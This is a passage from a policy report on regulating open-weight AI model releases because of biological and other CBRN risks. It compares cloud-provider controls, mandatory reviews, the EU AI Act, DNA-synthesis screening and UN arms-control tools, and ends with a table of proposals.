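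For the largest models, cloud companies may be better placed than hosting sites to restrict access. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs far more computing power than a home computer has, so most individuals would have to rent machines to run it. But a company that rents out bare machines doesn't normally see which models its customers run. To restrict access, it would have to inspect customers' work, which many businesses would refuse to accept, or at least check who its customers are. These controls also wouldn't cover smaller models, which people can run without the cloud.

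MacCarthy concedes that companies and servers outside American jurisdiction are the real difficulty. He proposes that the United States cooperate with China on narrow technical dangers, including biological weapons. He thinks it would have more to bargain with if foreign developers had to pass an American review to enter the American market.

Other writers would put duties on intermediaries without letting the government block many releases. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) proposes dropping export controls that don't work and placing duties on the firms that provide access to models. *Responsibility follows control* would assign each duty to whoever controls the relevant decision. It would let the government block a release only if there were extraordinary evidence and rules for products and their use couldn't prevent a serious danger in time. Those conditions are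 reasonable for most software, but with a biological weapon, good evidence might arrive only after the attack, and the people running the model privately would be in control.

### Controls on materials and synthetic DNA

Suppliers of materials can refuse a suspicious customer no matter which model the customer used, so their checks are the most reliable complement to any rule on releasing models.

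Governments already guard fissile material, license radioactive sources and restrict the chemicals listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Hospitals can replace some radioactive sources with X-ray machines. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. In 2024 the US government told institutions that receive federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. A condition on federal money covers many university laboratories but leaves out buyers without it. In May 2025, an executive order called for the government to revise or replace the 2024 rules.

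In the earlier invented example, publishing a capable model's weights brought the yearly chance of an attack to 3.0%. If better screening and custody halved each group's chance, the yearly figure would fall to about 1.5%, which is lower than both the 2.2% for offering the same model only as a closed service and the 2.0% for having no capable model at all. Combining these controls with a closed service would bring it down to about 1.1%.

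Nobody knows whether real purchasing controls would halve the risk. They would probably work best against novices, who have to buy nearly everything and who feature in most worries about language models. They would do less to stop scientists who already have a laboratory and permission to order what they need, such as those in Anthropic's biological cases, and almost nothing to stop a state that makes its own materials. Honest laboratories would face longer waits and higher prices, but nobody would lose access to a model.

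UN Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, already requires all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups and to control related materials, equipment and technology. Whether a model's weights could count as related technology is an open question. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has been studying a wider version of this question. *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) announced its project to map how malicious actors could get AI capabilities and then judge how well existing arms-control tools would work against that.

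### Comparing the proposals

In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, published by UNIDIR in November 2026, Lopez Conte describes a growing risk that open-source AI will spread to malicious groups outside state control, and finds that policy has not kept pace with innovation. The table compares the main rules and proposals by what triggers them, who must act, whether they apply to foreign releases, and what they cost.

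| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Who must act | Foreign releases | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Advanced hacking ability | Developers that volunteer | Unlikely, and open weights reportedly exempt | Up to 30 days' delay |
| Mandatory review (MacCarthy) | Failing a safety review | Developers, hosting sites, cloud companies | Yes, within the US market | Honest American users lose the banned models |
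| EU AI Act | Computing power used in training, or designation | Developers | Yes, if offered in the EU | Testing costs, and perhaps later releases in Europe |
| Tiered release (CFG) | Too little evidence of safety | Developers | Only where governments adopt it | Useful models stay closed while evidence is uncertain |
| China's draft controls | Export of a listed technology | Chinese exporters | Covers only exports from China | Other countries may get new models late or not at all |
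| Screening of materials and DNA | A suspicious order or buyer | Suppliers | Works whichever model the buyer used | Delay and expense for laboratories |

The trigger in the American order is the worst fit for CBRN risk, because a test of hacking ability doesn't measure ability in virology. The EU's trigger is broader but indirect. Reviews like those MacCarthy and CFG propose could test for CBRN ability directly. But regulators would have to choose a threshold, and the existing evidence comes mostly from written tests and small trials.

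Estimates of the benefits lost by restricting open models are very rough. CFG cites a study's estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but that figure covers all open-source software, most of which is unrelated to AI. A rule that kept a few dangerous models closed would sacrifice only a small part of that benefit, and those models might still be available as hosted services.

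Of the eight companies behind the leading open-weight models in late 2026, five are Chinese, two are American and one is French. A rule that bound only American developers would leave the other six free to publish.
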